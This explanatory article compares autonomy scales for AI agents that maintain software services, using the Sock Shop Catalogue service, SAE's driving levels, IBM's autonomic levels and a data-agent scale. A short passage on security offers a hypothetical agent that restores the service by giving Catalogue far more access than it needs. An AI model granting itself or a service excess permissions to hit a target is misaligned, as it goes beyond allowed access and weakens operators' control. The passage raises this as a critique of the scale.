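# Autonomy levels for AI agents that maintain software services

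## What does maintaining a software service involve?

A software service is a program that runs continuously and answers requests from people or other programs. Maintaining it means keeping it available, correct and fast enough while traffic changes, machines fail and programmers release new versions. Companies have traditionally given this work to engineers who take turns being on call to respond at any hour when something breaks. Autonomy levels grade how much of the work an AI agent can do without such an engineer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-defined scale in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. It has five levels, from carrying out a single command to finding, diagnosing and repairing failures unprompted.

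### The Catalogue service

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop for socks. Ian Crosby, one of its builders, recalls in InfoQ's *Introducing Sock Shop* that the team built the first version in two weeks so that the software company Weaveworks could demonstrate its products on it. Sock Shop is made up of small programs, or microservices, instead of the one large program a conventional shop might use. A front end produces the web pages, the Catalogue service handles the product list, and separate services handle shopping carts, orders, payment and user accounts. These services send each other requests over the network.

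The shop is split into more services than most real shops would want. Weaveworks' *Shop Sock*, a workshop page, warns readers not to copy the design, because the shop's makers wanted as many services as possible. The shop's maintainers have since retired the code, but researchers still break it on purpose to study failures. For example, *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses 125 recorded failures from it, covering five types of fault in five services.

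Catalogue runs in containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and keeps it separate from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts, restarts and scales containers, runs them in pods. A pod holds a single container, or several that use the same storage and network connection (Kubernetes, *Pods*). Operators usually run several identical pods of a service, called replicas, behind a load balancer that divides requests among them. *Signalling Health for Improved Kubernetes Microservice Availability* (Roberts, Archibald and Trinder, 2025) describes a Sock Shop deployment with three pods per service. Catalogue stores its data in a separate database service, catalogue-db.

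Some maintenance happens here without any engineer or any AI. Kubernetes sends each container small test requests, or probes, at regular intervals. If a container repeatedly fails its readiness probe, Kubernetes stops sending customers' requests to that pod; if it repeatedly fails its liveness probe, Kubernetes restarts the container. Roberts and colleagues estimate the average time to detect a dead container as

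T ≈ (N − ½) · I + L

where N is the number of consecutive failures that Kubernetes requires, I is the interval between probes and L is the time one probe takes. The half is there because a container dies, on average, midway between two probes. With Sock Shop's default of three failures at three-second intervals, and 0.2 seconds per probe, the formula gives 7.7 seconds; the measured figure was 8.7. Probing every second and acting on the first failure brought it down to 0.7 seconds. But that setting also mistook working containers for dead ones, and the needless restarts cost 4% of availability. So even this very simple piece of automated maintenance trades speed against false alarms.

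Probes also miss many problems. For example, Catalogue can pass every probe and still be too slow to use. Operators therefore collect metrics, logs, and traces. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as processor (CPU) use or requests per second. In Sock Shop, a monitoring program named Prometheus collects them. Logs are lines of text that a program writes as it runs. A trace shows which services a single request passed through and how long it spent in each.

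The usual metric for speed is P99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests do not exceed. An average can hide slow requests. If 98 out of 100 requests take 50 milliseconds and the other two take three seconds, the mean is only 109 milliseconds, but the P99 is three seconds.

A service-level objective (SLO) sets a measurable target for such a metric. Zhang and colleagues set three for Sock Shop: every component stays in Kubernetes' READY state, CPU and memory use stay under 50% of what each component may use, and P99 latency stays stable and averages below 200 milliseconds. Customers would notice a breach of the latency target. The CPU target is more of an early warning, because high CPU use makes requests queue and latency grow, as Xin, Chen and Zhao (2022) note in *CausalRCA*.

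When a metric crosses a limit, monitoring software sends the on-call engineer an alert. The limit may be a fixed number or may be calculated from the service's own history. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) describes a common method of the second kind, which flags any value more than three standard deviations above the normal mean.

### One incident, from alert to recovery

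*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure in which a new release of a payment service stores objects in memory and never discards them. (AIOps is machine learning applied to running IT systems.) Suppose the same mistake reaches Catalogue. As memory fills, the program pauses more often to reclaim space and responds more slowly. When the front end has waited too long for a response, it resends the request, which adds traffic to a service that already cannot keep up. Pages load slowly, and some customers leave.

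**Detection.** An alert wakes the engineer because the front end's P99 latency has passed 200 milliseconds. The engineer checks that the problem is real, estimates how many customers it affects, and works out which other alerts belong to the same event. Zhao and colleagues treat this sorting as a separate stage, called triage. They define an incident as a period in which a service violates an objective or credibly threatens to, so work on an incident can start before any customer complains.

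**Diagnosis**, or root cause analysis, is the search for the condition that produced the failure. The front end's CPU and memory look normal, but a trace of one slow request shows that nearly all the time went into the call to Catalogue. Catalogue's memory use has been climbing for hours, and the deployment record shows a new release shortly before the climb began. The engineer also considers other explanations. Catalogue's request rate is up, but many of the requests are repeats, so the increase doesn't look like a surge of customers. The database, catalogue-db, could be slow, so the engineer checks its response times.

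Zhao and colleagues limit how far back the search goes by defining the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. Here, that condition is the release. The root cause doesn't have to be the first event in time or the component with the most alarming graph.

**Repair**, or mitigation, is any action that restores the service, whether or not it removes the defect. Restarting the Catalogue pods empties their memory and lowers latency until the memory fills again. Adding replicas spreads the load and gives engineers more time. Rolling back to the previous release removes the cause. Xin and colleagues point out that restarting a whole service is simple but may not cure the problem and is more likely to disturb other services; when the problem is a shortage of resources, adding capacity restores service sooner. An engineer may still reasonably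 restart first to give customers some relief during the investigation, but the restart changes the evidence the investigation depends on.

**Confirmation of recovery.** A rollback command that returns without an error shows only that Kubernetes accepted the instruction. The engineer waits for the new pods to become ready, then checks the latency metric that triggered the alarm. Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete only when the SLO and any queues of waiting work are back to an acceptable state. The engineer then starts the slower work of fixing the code and adding a test or monitor that would catch the mistake next time.

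### Why symptoms appear away from the cause

In the Catalogue incident the alert named the wrong service, which is a normal result of building software from parts that wait for each other. Whatever slows Catalogue slows everything that calls it. Similarly, Catalogue's health probe includes a call to catalogue-db, so a database failure can make Catalogue appear to be down. Roberts and colleagues describe this happening when Sock Shop starts up on certain other container managers, which begin probing immediately. Catalogue's probes fail because the database is not yet available, and the container manager restarts Catalogue containers that needed no restart.

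Automatic responses can also spread the damage. Roberts and colleagues describe an incident at the delivery company DoorDash in which a service became slow and the containers that called it began to fail their readiness probes. Traffic moved to the containers that still passed, and their CPU use and response times then rose. Engineers call this kind of spread a cascading failure.

Individual signals are therefore weak evidence of what caused a failure. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) describes latency rises and logged errors as partial and indirect signs that rarely identify a root cause alone. Still, in the tests in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, a simple statistical method with no map of which service calls which ranked the correct root cause first in 75% of the Sock Shop failures and in its top three in 97%.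 Those faults were deliberately injected into a small system. Anyone investigating a real failure also has to deal with missing logs, traces that cover only a sample of requests, and clocks that are out of sync between machines.

### How an agent acts on a service

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a query or command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. The loop ends when the goal is met or the agent stops and reports failure. For Zhao and colleagues, the important property is that each step depends on the previous result, whereas a fixed pipeline follows the same path for every incident. An agent that finds high latency can request traces, and if the traces point to Catalogue, it can look up recent releases.

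An agent working on Catalogue mostly does what the engineer would do at a keyboard. It queries Prometheus for the last few minutes of P99 latency. It uses kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, to look at the pods (`kubectl get pod -l name=catalogue`), read their logs, restart them, change the number of replicas or roll back a release. It can also edit the configuration file that specifies how Catalogue should run, including its software version, memory limit and number of replicas. Once the agent submits the edited file, Kubernetes adjusts the running system to match.

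Small details matter a great deal in maintenance. Zhang and colleagues saw agents look for Catalogue's pods under the label `app` when Sock Shop uses `name`, an error that disrupts all the later steps because many other commands rely on the same label. Empty search results are also easy to misread as a sign that nothing is wrong, and the researchers warn the model in its written instructions that empty output may mean a faulty command. They also tell it to wait after each change, for example for two minutes, and then check whether the problem is gone.

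Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that language models are useful for maintaining services because much of the context an operator needs exists only as prose, in manuals, work orders, handover notes and the comments programmers attach to their changes. They also warn that when one system both interprets the evidence and carries out the commands, a misread graph or a vague instruction can lead to a change to a live service.

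### The older ambition: autonomic computing

The hope of software that looks after itself is more than twenty years old. In October 2001 IBM warned that the growing complexity of software was becoming the main obstacle to progress in the industry. Two of its researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), set out the proposed remedy in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, the article whose title Zhang and colleagues later borrowed. They wanted systems that manage themselves according to goals that administrators set. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Self-management had four aims:

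- **Self-configuration:** components install and connect themselves according to high-level policies. A new version of Catalogue would register itself, and the rest of the shop would adapt.
- **Self-optimization:** the system keeps looking for ways to run faster or more cheaply, for example by tuning settings that few people know how to set by hand.
- **Self-healing:** the system detects, diagnoses and repairs localized faults, as the engineer did in the Catalogue incident.
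- **Self-protection:** the system defends itself against attacks, and against cascading failures that self-healing has not stopped.

To pursue these aims, each component gets an autonomic manager, a program that controls it. The manager monitors the component, analyzes the measurements, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. Engineers now call this design MAPE-K, after the four activities and the knowledge they share. For Catalogue, that knowledge would include the SLOs, the list of services that depend on it and its release history. The on-call engineer's work that night fits the same loop, with confirmation of recovery as the next round of monitoring.

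Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would at first only collect information, later suggest actions, and eventually make and carry out lower-level decisions as trust in them grew. They also foresaw that, even with better technology, a self-managing system would reduce everyday human error but magnify any error in the goals themselves. For example, a system whose only goal is low CPU use could meet it by turning customers away.

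The early systems mostly ran on rules that programmers wrote in advance, which work well when the cause of trouble is predictable. For example, the rule "if Catalogue's P99 latency exceeds 200 milliseconds, add a replica" is a good response to a busy afternoon. But it only delays the trouble if the cause is the faulty release, and it may well make matters worse if catalogue-db is the bottleneck. Although the programmer can add a condition for each of these cases, the services, their versions and the connections between them keep changing, so the next failure may match none of the conditions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main weakness of the rule-based systems was that they could not adapt to situations that called for context and judgement.

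Kephart and Chess believed that the goal could be reached with time and patience, without fully solving artificial intelligence. Two decades later, Zhang and colleagues judged that it was still out of reach, and that overcoming many of the remaining obstacles depended on advances in AI.

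## What do the levels of driving automation classify?

Scales for AI agents that maintain services borrow their numbered form from a scale for cars. Engineers call that scale J3016, after the document number of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued the document in 2014 and wrote the current edition, from April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). DIN, the German standards institute, reports in its project entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* that a revision of the ISO version has been in progress since August 2023.

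The six levels classify how a person and a machine divide the work of driving while an automated feature is on. SAE International first breaks that work into parts to specify exactly who does what.

### The parts of the work

The **dynamic driving task** is all the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers and signaling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so navigation software that picks a route automates none of the task.

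**Object and event detection and response** means watching the road and responding to it. The driver or the system has to notice something, recognize what it is, prepare a response and carry it out. This is the hard part to automate. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said that engineers could already automate steering and speed, but not together with complete detection and response.

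The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which a feature is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away, only by day and only on specified roads.

**Fallback** is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of those conditions. A person may take over the driving, or the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a **minimal risk condition**, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. On a freeway, this might mean pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights. SAE International treats fallback as a separate ability from driving because a system that drives well in a traffic jam may still be unable to reach a safe stop after a sensor fails.

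### The six levels

Four questions are enough to place a feature on the scale.

| Driving Level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over on failure? | Under which conditions? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving Level 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Automatic emergency braking |
| Driving Level 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Adaptive cruise control |
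| Driving Level 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | GM's Super Cruise |
| Driving Level 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited | Honda's 2021 system in Japan |
| Driving Level 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited | Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks |
| Driving Level 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver can manage | None |

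Despite its name, driving Level 0 includes some automatic features. Automatic emergency braking belongs at this level because it acts only for a moment, so the driver still performs the whole driving task. Ordinary cruise control also belongs here because it holds a set speed regardless of the car in front.

Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 driving automation because it slows down to keep a gap from the car in front. The driver steers, and brakes if the system fails to keep that gap in a curve.

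At driving Level 2, the system controls steering and speed together. Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot are both at this level. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they are still driving, Wendling explained, because they have to watch for hazards it may not warn them about, such as an object falling off the truck ahead. A camera tracks the driver's face, and Super Cruise turns itself off if the driver pays too little attention.

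At driving Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within the conditions it is designed for, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. That person must still be qualified to drive and able to respond when the system issues a request to intervene. A typical Level 3 feature drives in slow, dense freeway traffic and hands back control when the jam clears. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021) reports that Honda announced the first certified driving Level 3 car in March 2021, with a certificate from Japan's transport ministry.

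At driving Level 4, the system also performs the fallback, so a person in the driver's seat may sleep. Waymo and several Chinese companies now carry passengers in driverless taxis in limited parts of certain cities. In June 2026, regulators approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

Driving Level 5 removes the limits on conditions. The system must be able to drive on any road in its region, and in any weather, that a typically skilled person could handle. It may still pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver would have to do the same.

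### Features, roles and performance

A level applies to a feature while that feature is in use. One car may have adaptive cruise control at driving Level 1, a highway feature at driving Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at driving Level 3 and automated valet parking at driving Level 4. The owner might use all four on the way to work. Calling the whole car "Level 4" would therefore mislead a buyer, because the features used for most of the trip are at lower levels.

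The level also depends on what the feature and the person are each supposed to do, and the manufacturer assigns it on that basis. SAE International does not derive the level from a success rate, and considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would establish it. A feature stays at driving Level 3 even if the person responsible for fallback falls asleep. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver on board is still at driving Level 4 if its makers intend the finished product to run without one.

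Wendling's example of a double-parked car shows that the driving level depends on whether a person or the vehicle performs the maneuver, even when the outcome is the same. The parked car blocks a driverless vehicle's lane, and the vehicle can pass only by crossing into the opposing lane, so it signals an operations center. The vehicle is at driving Level 3 if an employee there steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, and at driving Level 4 if the employee sends an instruction and the vehicle carries out the maneuver itself.

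*Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to J3016, treats the level and the operating conditions together as the developer's promise to the public. This reading is useful because a promise sets out what people may rely on without proving that the developer will keep it. The developer also chooses what to promise. Philip Koopman (2022), who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, warned in *What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?* that some manufacturers would misuse the driving Level 2 label to evade regulation.

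A higher driving level does not mean a safer or more sophisticated system. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have operated at driving Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out other traffic. SAE International notes that a driving Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology than these shuttles. J3016 sets no safety requirements, so a feature can meet the definition of driving Level 4 and still crash too often.

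### The border between driving Levels 2 and 3

The most important boundary on the scale is between driving Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for watching the road passes from the human to the machine. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the human's job at driving Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". At driving Level 3, the system drives, and the human must be available to take over on request.

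SAE International uses the term "receptivity" for this availability and distinguishes it from monitoring. People can respond to a fire alarm without watching it. Similarly, the person in a Level 3 car that is driving itself should notice a request to intervene, or a burst tire that pulls the car to one side, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

A handover might begin when a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer detect objects reliably. The system issues a request to intervene, slows down and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel.

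This is a weak safeguard if the problem is urgent. Koopman argues in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) that a person may need 10 seconds, 30 seconds or longer to resume driving. Wendling likewise told Brooke and Visnic that a system cannot sensibly hand over in a safety-critical, time-critical situation, and that German law already reflects this. The vehicle has to handle the emergency itself and hand over afterwards. The human at driving Level 3 is therefore a backup for problems that develop slowly, and the system has to recognize those problems early enough to ask for help. Koopman considers this early recognition one of the hardest problems in the field, because machine learning performs poorly in situations missing from its training.

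The person may also fail to respond. Slides from the University of Tsukuba, drawing on a 2018 critique by Inagaki and Sheridan, question whether a system should switch off a set time after asking the person to take over. J3016 allows for a last resort in which the vehicle stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. But manufacturers don't have to provide it, and SAE International places it outside the scope of the levels. A car stopped in a freeway lane after the jam has cleared is also in some danger. In Koopman's view, a driving Level 3 system that keeps its occupants reasonably safe until they respond is already close to driving Level 4.

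Sudden takeovers are a problem at driving Level 2 as well, even though the driver is supposed to be watching constantly. Koopman argues that people stop paying attention when they rarely have to intervene, so improving the automation can make the car and driver together less safe. Supervising can also be harder than driving. If a fire truck is stopped in the lane ahead, the driver has to guess whether the car has detected it, and waiting to find out leaves less time to brake.

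The evidence for the size of this effect is poor. Koopman points to fatal crashes in which cars with automated steering and speed drove under crossing trucks, but his graph of falling attention is conceptual rather than measured. He explains that good figures were lacking in 2022 because US manufacturers had to report certain crashes but not the number of miles driven, so nobody could calculate reliable crash rates from public data. The mechanism is plausible, and manufacturers take it seriously enough to install cameras that watch the driver, but these cases don't show how many crashes it causes.

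Some companies sell features as "Level 2+", a label that J3016 rules out. Wendling insists that there are no levels in between, and that a feature is at driving Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching in case the system makes a mistake. Koopman would make the label official for features that can also turn at intersections or take freeway ramps, and would regulate them like driving Level 3. Wendling classifies features by what the driver is responsible for, while Koopman wants regulators to consider what a normal person will actually do after hours of nearly perfect automation. Wendling's rule is clearer, but for a regulator who wants to prevent crashes, drivers' actual behavior matters more.

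### Criticisms of the levels

The most common complaint is that people read the levels as a ladder of progress. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews objections that the scale makes automation seem to advance in a straight line, with more always better. SAE International replies in the text of J3016 that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names, not ranks. That is a fair answer to anyone who misquotes the document, but it is hard to see the numbers 0 to 5 and not rank them. In the document's history section, SAE itself credits the drafters with providing "a step-wise progression through the levels". Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers with names such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation".

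It is harder to say how much the scale confuses the public. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when no driving Level 3 car was on sale there. Marketing probably causes much of this confusion. In another study they cite, four out of ten vehicles had driving Level 2 features with "pilot" in the name. Wendling defends J3016 as an engineering document for people who will read its definitions, and argues that critics could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. But the definitions confuse experts too. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance at driving Level 1, whereas J3016 excludes it from the scale because it intervenes only momentarily.

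A second criticism is that the levels hide human work. They present automation as replacing a driver, and Kim and colleagues note that this leaves little room for a person and a system to steer together. J3016 does define some human roles, including the remote assistants who advise driverless vehicles and the dispatchers who put them into service. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the document's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 expanded over time to recognize human roles. But the level number doesn't show how much human work a service needs. A taxi company with one remote assistant for every two cars and a company with one for every thousand could both operate at driving Level 4, although their staffing costs would be very different.

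Critics also object that the levels ignore the conditions in which a system works. SAE International agrees that a system's role and its operating conditions are independent, and says it combined them in one scale for simplicity. It recommends stating both, for example "driving Level 4, at low speeds in designated urban centers". This works only if people use the full description, and they often mention just the number. Kim and colleagues would go further and describe the system's abilities and conditions separately from the human's responsibilities.

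J3016 requires features at driving Levels 3 and 4 to enforce their own stated operating conditions, but it doesn't require this at driving Level 2. Koopman objects that a Level 2 feature meant only for divided highways may therefore activate on a road with cross-streets, where safety depends on the driver having read the manual.

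## What are the five levels of autonomous service maintenance?

A maintenance level describes the hardest kind of task that an agent can complete on a running service. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, maintenance Levels 1 and 2 cover work that a person requests. Levels 3, 4 and 5 cover detecting, diagnosing and repairing incidents. At these levels, the agent receives a description of a healthy service instead of a request.

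| Maintenance Level | Ability added | What the agent receives | What it produces | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simple step following | Finding the right command | An instruction that names the action | The command, its result and a report | The action has taken effect |
| 2, deterministic task automation | Planning the steps | A task without the steps | A plan, carried out and checked | The task is complete |
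| 3, proactive issue detection | Noticing that something is wrong | A definition of "healthy" | A verdict on the service | The verdict is correct |
| 4, automatic root cause analysis | Explaining the problem | An unhealthy service with its metrics and logs | A named cause | The cause is the right one |
| 5, full self-maintenance | Choosing and carrying out a repair | An unhealthy service, with or without a known cause | A changed service and a final check | The problem is gone |

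### Catalogue at each level

Suppose that the faulty release of Catalogue, the one that never frees its memory, goes live on a quiet evening.

At **maintenance Level 1**, the agent carries out a specific instruction from an engineer. For example, an engineer who has noticed slow pages and decided that more replicas will help tells the agent to scale Catalogue's replicas to 3. The agent finds the service's name in Kubernetes, runs the kubectl command and checks that three pods are ready. Zhang and colleagues place seven tasks at this level, including restarting every pod, rolling back to version 0.3.4 and reporting the P99 latency. The engineer is responsible for whether the instruction makes sense, so the agent passes even if the program has a leak that all three replicas share.

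At **maintenance Level 2**, the engineer specifies a result, such as a P99 latency below 300 milliseconds for Catalogue, and the agent chooses the method. The agent measures the latency, looks at CPU use, decides between more replicas and a higher CPU limit, waits, and measures again. In another task, the engineer requests automatic scaling "with sensible thresholds", so the agent must also decide what is sensible for Catalogue. Four of the nine tasks at this level go to a manager agent, which divides the work among agents that each look after one service. In one of these four, the manager must bring the combined latency of Catalogue and the front end below 400 milliseconds.

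At **maintenance Level 3**, the agent checks a service's health without anyone having reported a problem. For example, it compares Catalogue with its three service-level objectives, finds a P99 latency of 260 milliseconds where the limit is 200, and reports that the service is unhealthy. If the service is healthy, the agent should say so, and an agent that raises the alarm at every check fails.

"Proactive" somewhat overstates what the agent did. In the tests, the researchers sent it a task that they described as a regular check, with the health criteria and the order of steps written out. The agent therefore didn't decide when to check or what counted as "healthy". It only had to find the problem without a hint that there was one.

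At **maintenance Level 4**, the agent explains the latency. Catalogue's memory use has climbed since the new release, so the agent names the release as the cause and treats the full memory as a symptom. The researchers could grade these answers easily because they had injected the faults themselves. After a real incident, engineers may argue for days about the cause.

At **maintenance Level 5**, the agent rolls back the release, waits for the new pods, checks that latency is back below 200 milliseconds and files a report on the incident, which the engineer reads in the morning.

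"Full self-maintenance" is narrower than its name suggests, because the scale covers only self-healing and self-optimization, two of the four aims of autonomic computing. Zhang and colleagues left the other two, self-configuration and self-protection, to later research. Some of their maintenance Level 1 tasks, such as creating Catalogue from its configuration file, involve configuration, but the agent does them when instructed.

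The five levels don't cover security. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), IBM's Ganek and Corbi expected a self-protecting system to control who may use which resources, detect intrusions and keep backups. An agent can reach maintenance Level 5 without doing any of this. It could fix a failed connection between Catalogue and its database by giving Catalogue far more access than it needs, and the service would then meet all three objectives.

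Ganek and Corbi also wanted self-healing systems to predict some failures and prevent them from affecting applications, whereas a repair made after the service has broken earns full credit at maintenance Level 5.

### Where the scale comes from

Zhang and colleagues name the driving levels and a scale for personal assistants as the sources of their maintenance scale. The personal-assistant scale comes from *Personal LLM Agents* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language-model assistants that work with a person's own data and devices. The survey drew on conversations with 25 senior engineers, managers and researchers at eight companies that build such products. Its five "intelligence levels" are modeled on the driving levels, so the driving levels influenced the maintenance scale both directly and indirectly.

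At assistant Level 1, the bottom of that scale, the assistant follows exact steps, for example to open a messaging app. At assistant Level 2, it fills in the steps of a routine request, such as checking the weather in Beijing. At assistant Level 3, it has to plan and revise. If asked to tell Alice about tomorrow's schedule, it searches the calendar and chat history, writes a summary and sends it. Assistant Level 4 is the first at which it acts without a command. If the user falls in the bathroom, it detects the fall and decides whether to ask the user, alert the family or call for help. At assistant Level 5, it can attend a work meeting in the user's place.

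The maintenance scale keeps the names of the two lowest assistant levels word for word and replaces the upper three with the stages of an incident. The Level 2 name, "deterministic task automation", no longer fits very well. Li and colleagues call a task deterministic if a fixed sequence of actions completes it. A health check is close to that, but getting latency below 300 milliseconds requires the agent to try something, measure the effect and perhaps try something else, which Li and colleagues would place at assistant Level 3. Maintenance Level 2 therefore covers a wide range of tasks, and an agent that can do the easy ones may be far from able to do the hard ones.

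IBM had a five-level scale for the same ambition two decades earlier, although Zhang and colleagues don't list it as a source. Ganek and Corbi describe how a company's computing department might progress:

- **IBM Level 1, basic:** staff set up, monitor and replace each part of the system separately.
- **IBM Level 2, managed:** tools collect the data on a few screens, and staff analyze it and act.
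- **IBM Level 3, predictive:** the system connects the data and recommends actions, which staff approve and start.
- **IBM Level 4, adaptive:** the system acts by itself, and staff manage its performance against service-level agreements, the contracts that promise customers a certain quality of service.
- **IBM Level 5, autonomic:** business policies govern the system, and staff concentrate on what the business needs.

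At IBM Level 3, the system managing Catalogue would show the engineer a message recommending a rollback. At IBM Level 4, it would perform the rollback without the engineer's approval.

The two scales automate the work in opposite orders. IBM's starts with gathering information and lets the system act without approval only at the fourth level, which is similar to how Kephart and Chess expected trust to develop. An agent at maintenance Level 1 already changes the live service, and higher levels add judgment about when and why to do so. IBM's order is more cautious because a system that only recommends rollbacks can't break anything by performing one. The maintenance scale has no step at which a person approves the agent's plan.

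IBM also graded the whole department, including its procedures, tools, staff skills and the way the company measured the staff's work, so a better agent alone would not move a company up IBM's scale. At IBM Level 1 the company measured the time taken to fix problems, and at IBM Level 5 it measured the success of the business.

Even so, the amount of human work at a given level was not quite settled. Ganek and Corbi promised "minimal human interaction" at IBM Level 4. A year later, *The Autonomic Computing Vision* (Telford, 2004), a set of IBM slides, described the same level as "balanced human/system interaction", which is a large difference when planning night-shift staffing.

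### Comparison with the driving levels

The five levels are ordered by how much of the work the machine does, as in the driving standard, J3016, but much of the rest has changed.

| Element | Driving levels | Maintenance levels |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | A feature while it is in use | An agent |
| What separates the levels | Who does which part of the work | How demanding the task is |
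| Who assigns the level, and from what | The manufacturer, from the design | Researchers, from test results |
| Operating conditions | Part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| Fallback | Belongs to a person or to the system | Belongs to nobody in particular |
| The human's remaining duties | Listed for every level | Not listed |
| A system that only gives warnings | Outside the scale | Can show the ability of maintenance Level 3 |

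The last row shows how different the two scales are. SAE International excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver, because they do none of the driving. An agent that only detects that Catalogue is slow is comparable to such a warning system, but it reaches the third of five levels on the maintenance scale.

Readers may also wrongly equate maintenance Level 3 with driving Level 3, at which the person is allowed to stop watching the road. An engineer can't stop watching a service just because an agent has passed maintenance Level 3, since the result measures how often the agent detected problems and doesn't specify who watches for the ones it misses.

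**Operating conditions.** Zhang and colleagues tested the upper levels on one small web shop, Sock Shop, with three kinds of trouble: a broken program image, a pod whose CPU was fully occupied, and steadily rising traffic. In their discussion section, they acknowledge that Sock Shop lacks the scale and variety of a large cloud service. They also say they did not test gray failures, in which a component works badly while its health checks still pass, or metastable failures, in which an overload continues after its trigger has gone. Their headline result, that the system "achieves Level 3 autonomy", leaves out these limits, whereas an engineer reporting the level of a self-driving car would have to state where and under what conditions it applies.

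The scale doesn't define a **fallback**, although the test instructions contain the beginnings of one. The agent must try a few times to fix a problem before reporting it, and must report it if it persists. At driving Level 3, by contrast, the system requests help when it reaches its limits. The agent's report may also go to the manager agent, so there is no guarantee that a person is ready to take over.

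A safe fallback is harder to define for a software service than for a car, which can pull onto the shoulder when it cannot continue. A web shop that stops serving customers has failed at its purpose. For Catalogue, the closest equivalent is probably the last release that worked, which is available only if somebody has kept it and it still works with the database.

J3016 sets out what the user is responsible for at each level, but the maintenance scale describes only the agent. Two companies could therefore run the same agent at maintenance Level 4, one with an engineer reading every diagnosis and the other with nobody on call.

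A scale for software agents can keep this part of the driving standard. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades agents that work with databases and other data stores according to who organizes the work, who operates the system and who is accountable for the result. At its Level 1, here called data Level 1, a model suggests new settings for a slow database and a person applies them. At data Level 2, the agent reads the monitoring data and changes the settings itself, but within a procedure that people designed (Luo, Li and colleagues, *Data Agents*, 2026). At data Level 3, the agent designs the procedure under human supervision, and at data Level 4, it looks for problems unprompted and works without supervision.

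An operator can learn more about staffing from the data scale than from the maintenance scale. The data scale doesn't match the driving levels exactly, since a person still supervises at data Level 3 but no longer has to at driving Level 3. An agent that finds problems unprompted belongs at maintenance Level 3, but Zhu and colleagues reserve that skill for data Level 4. Anyone who reads "Level 3" in a product description therefore needs to know which scale the seller used.

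### Can an agent skip a level?

The driving levels build on each other by definition. A driving Level 4 feature performs the fallback as well as steering and watching the road, so it has every ability of a driving Level 3 feature. A single number could fully describe a maintenance agent only if the maintenance levels built on each other in the same way.

Maintenance Levels 1 and 2 look like foundations for the others. An agent that can't write a working kubectl command won't roll back a release, however well it understands the cause of the problem. The upper three levels follow the order in which a careful engineer would work through an incident, but a later stage doesn't always need the earlier one.

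Ordinary software already skips levels. A monitoring rule that sends an alert when P99 latency passes 200 milliseconds detects a problem but can't follow an instruction or make a plan. Kubernetes' automatic restarts go from detection to repair without diagnosis, and a restart is often enough to fix a container that has hung.

Agents can also restore a service without correctly diagnosing the fault. Zhang and colleagues instruct their agents to relieve a problem temporarily even if its cause is hard to identify. In all three trials with a broken Catalogue image, the manager and its agents restored the service, but the diagnosis was wrong in two of them. In two of the three trials with an overloaded CPU, the manager never assigned the analysis, but its agents still restored both affected services. These two trials produced no score for maintenance Level 4 because no agent attempted a diagnosis.

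A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a repair. When the Catalogue agent worked alone, it named the right cause six times but fixed the problem in only two of those cases. In one of the others, it understood that the CPU was overloaded but then reduced the amount of CPU that Catalogue requested. Its only other successful repair came after a diagnosis that the researchers marked as a failure. These few results from one model, GPT-4 Turbo, show that an agent can skip a stage, but not how often agents in general do.

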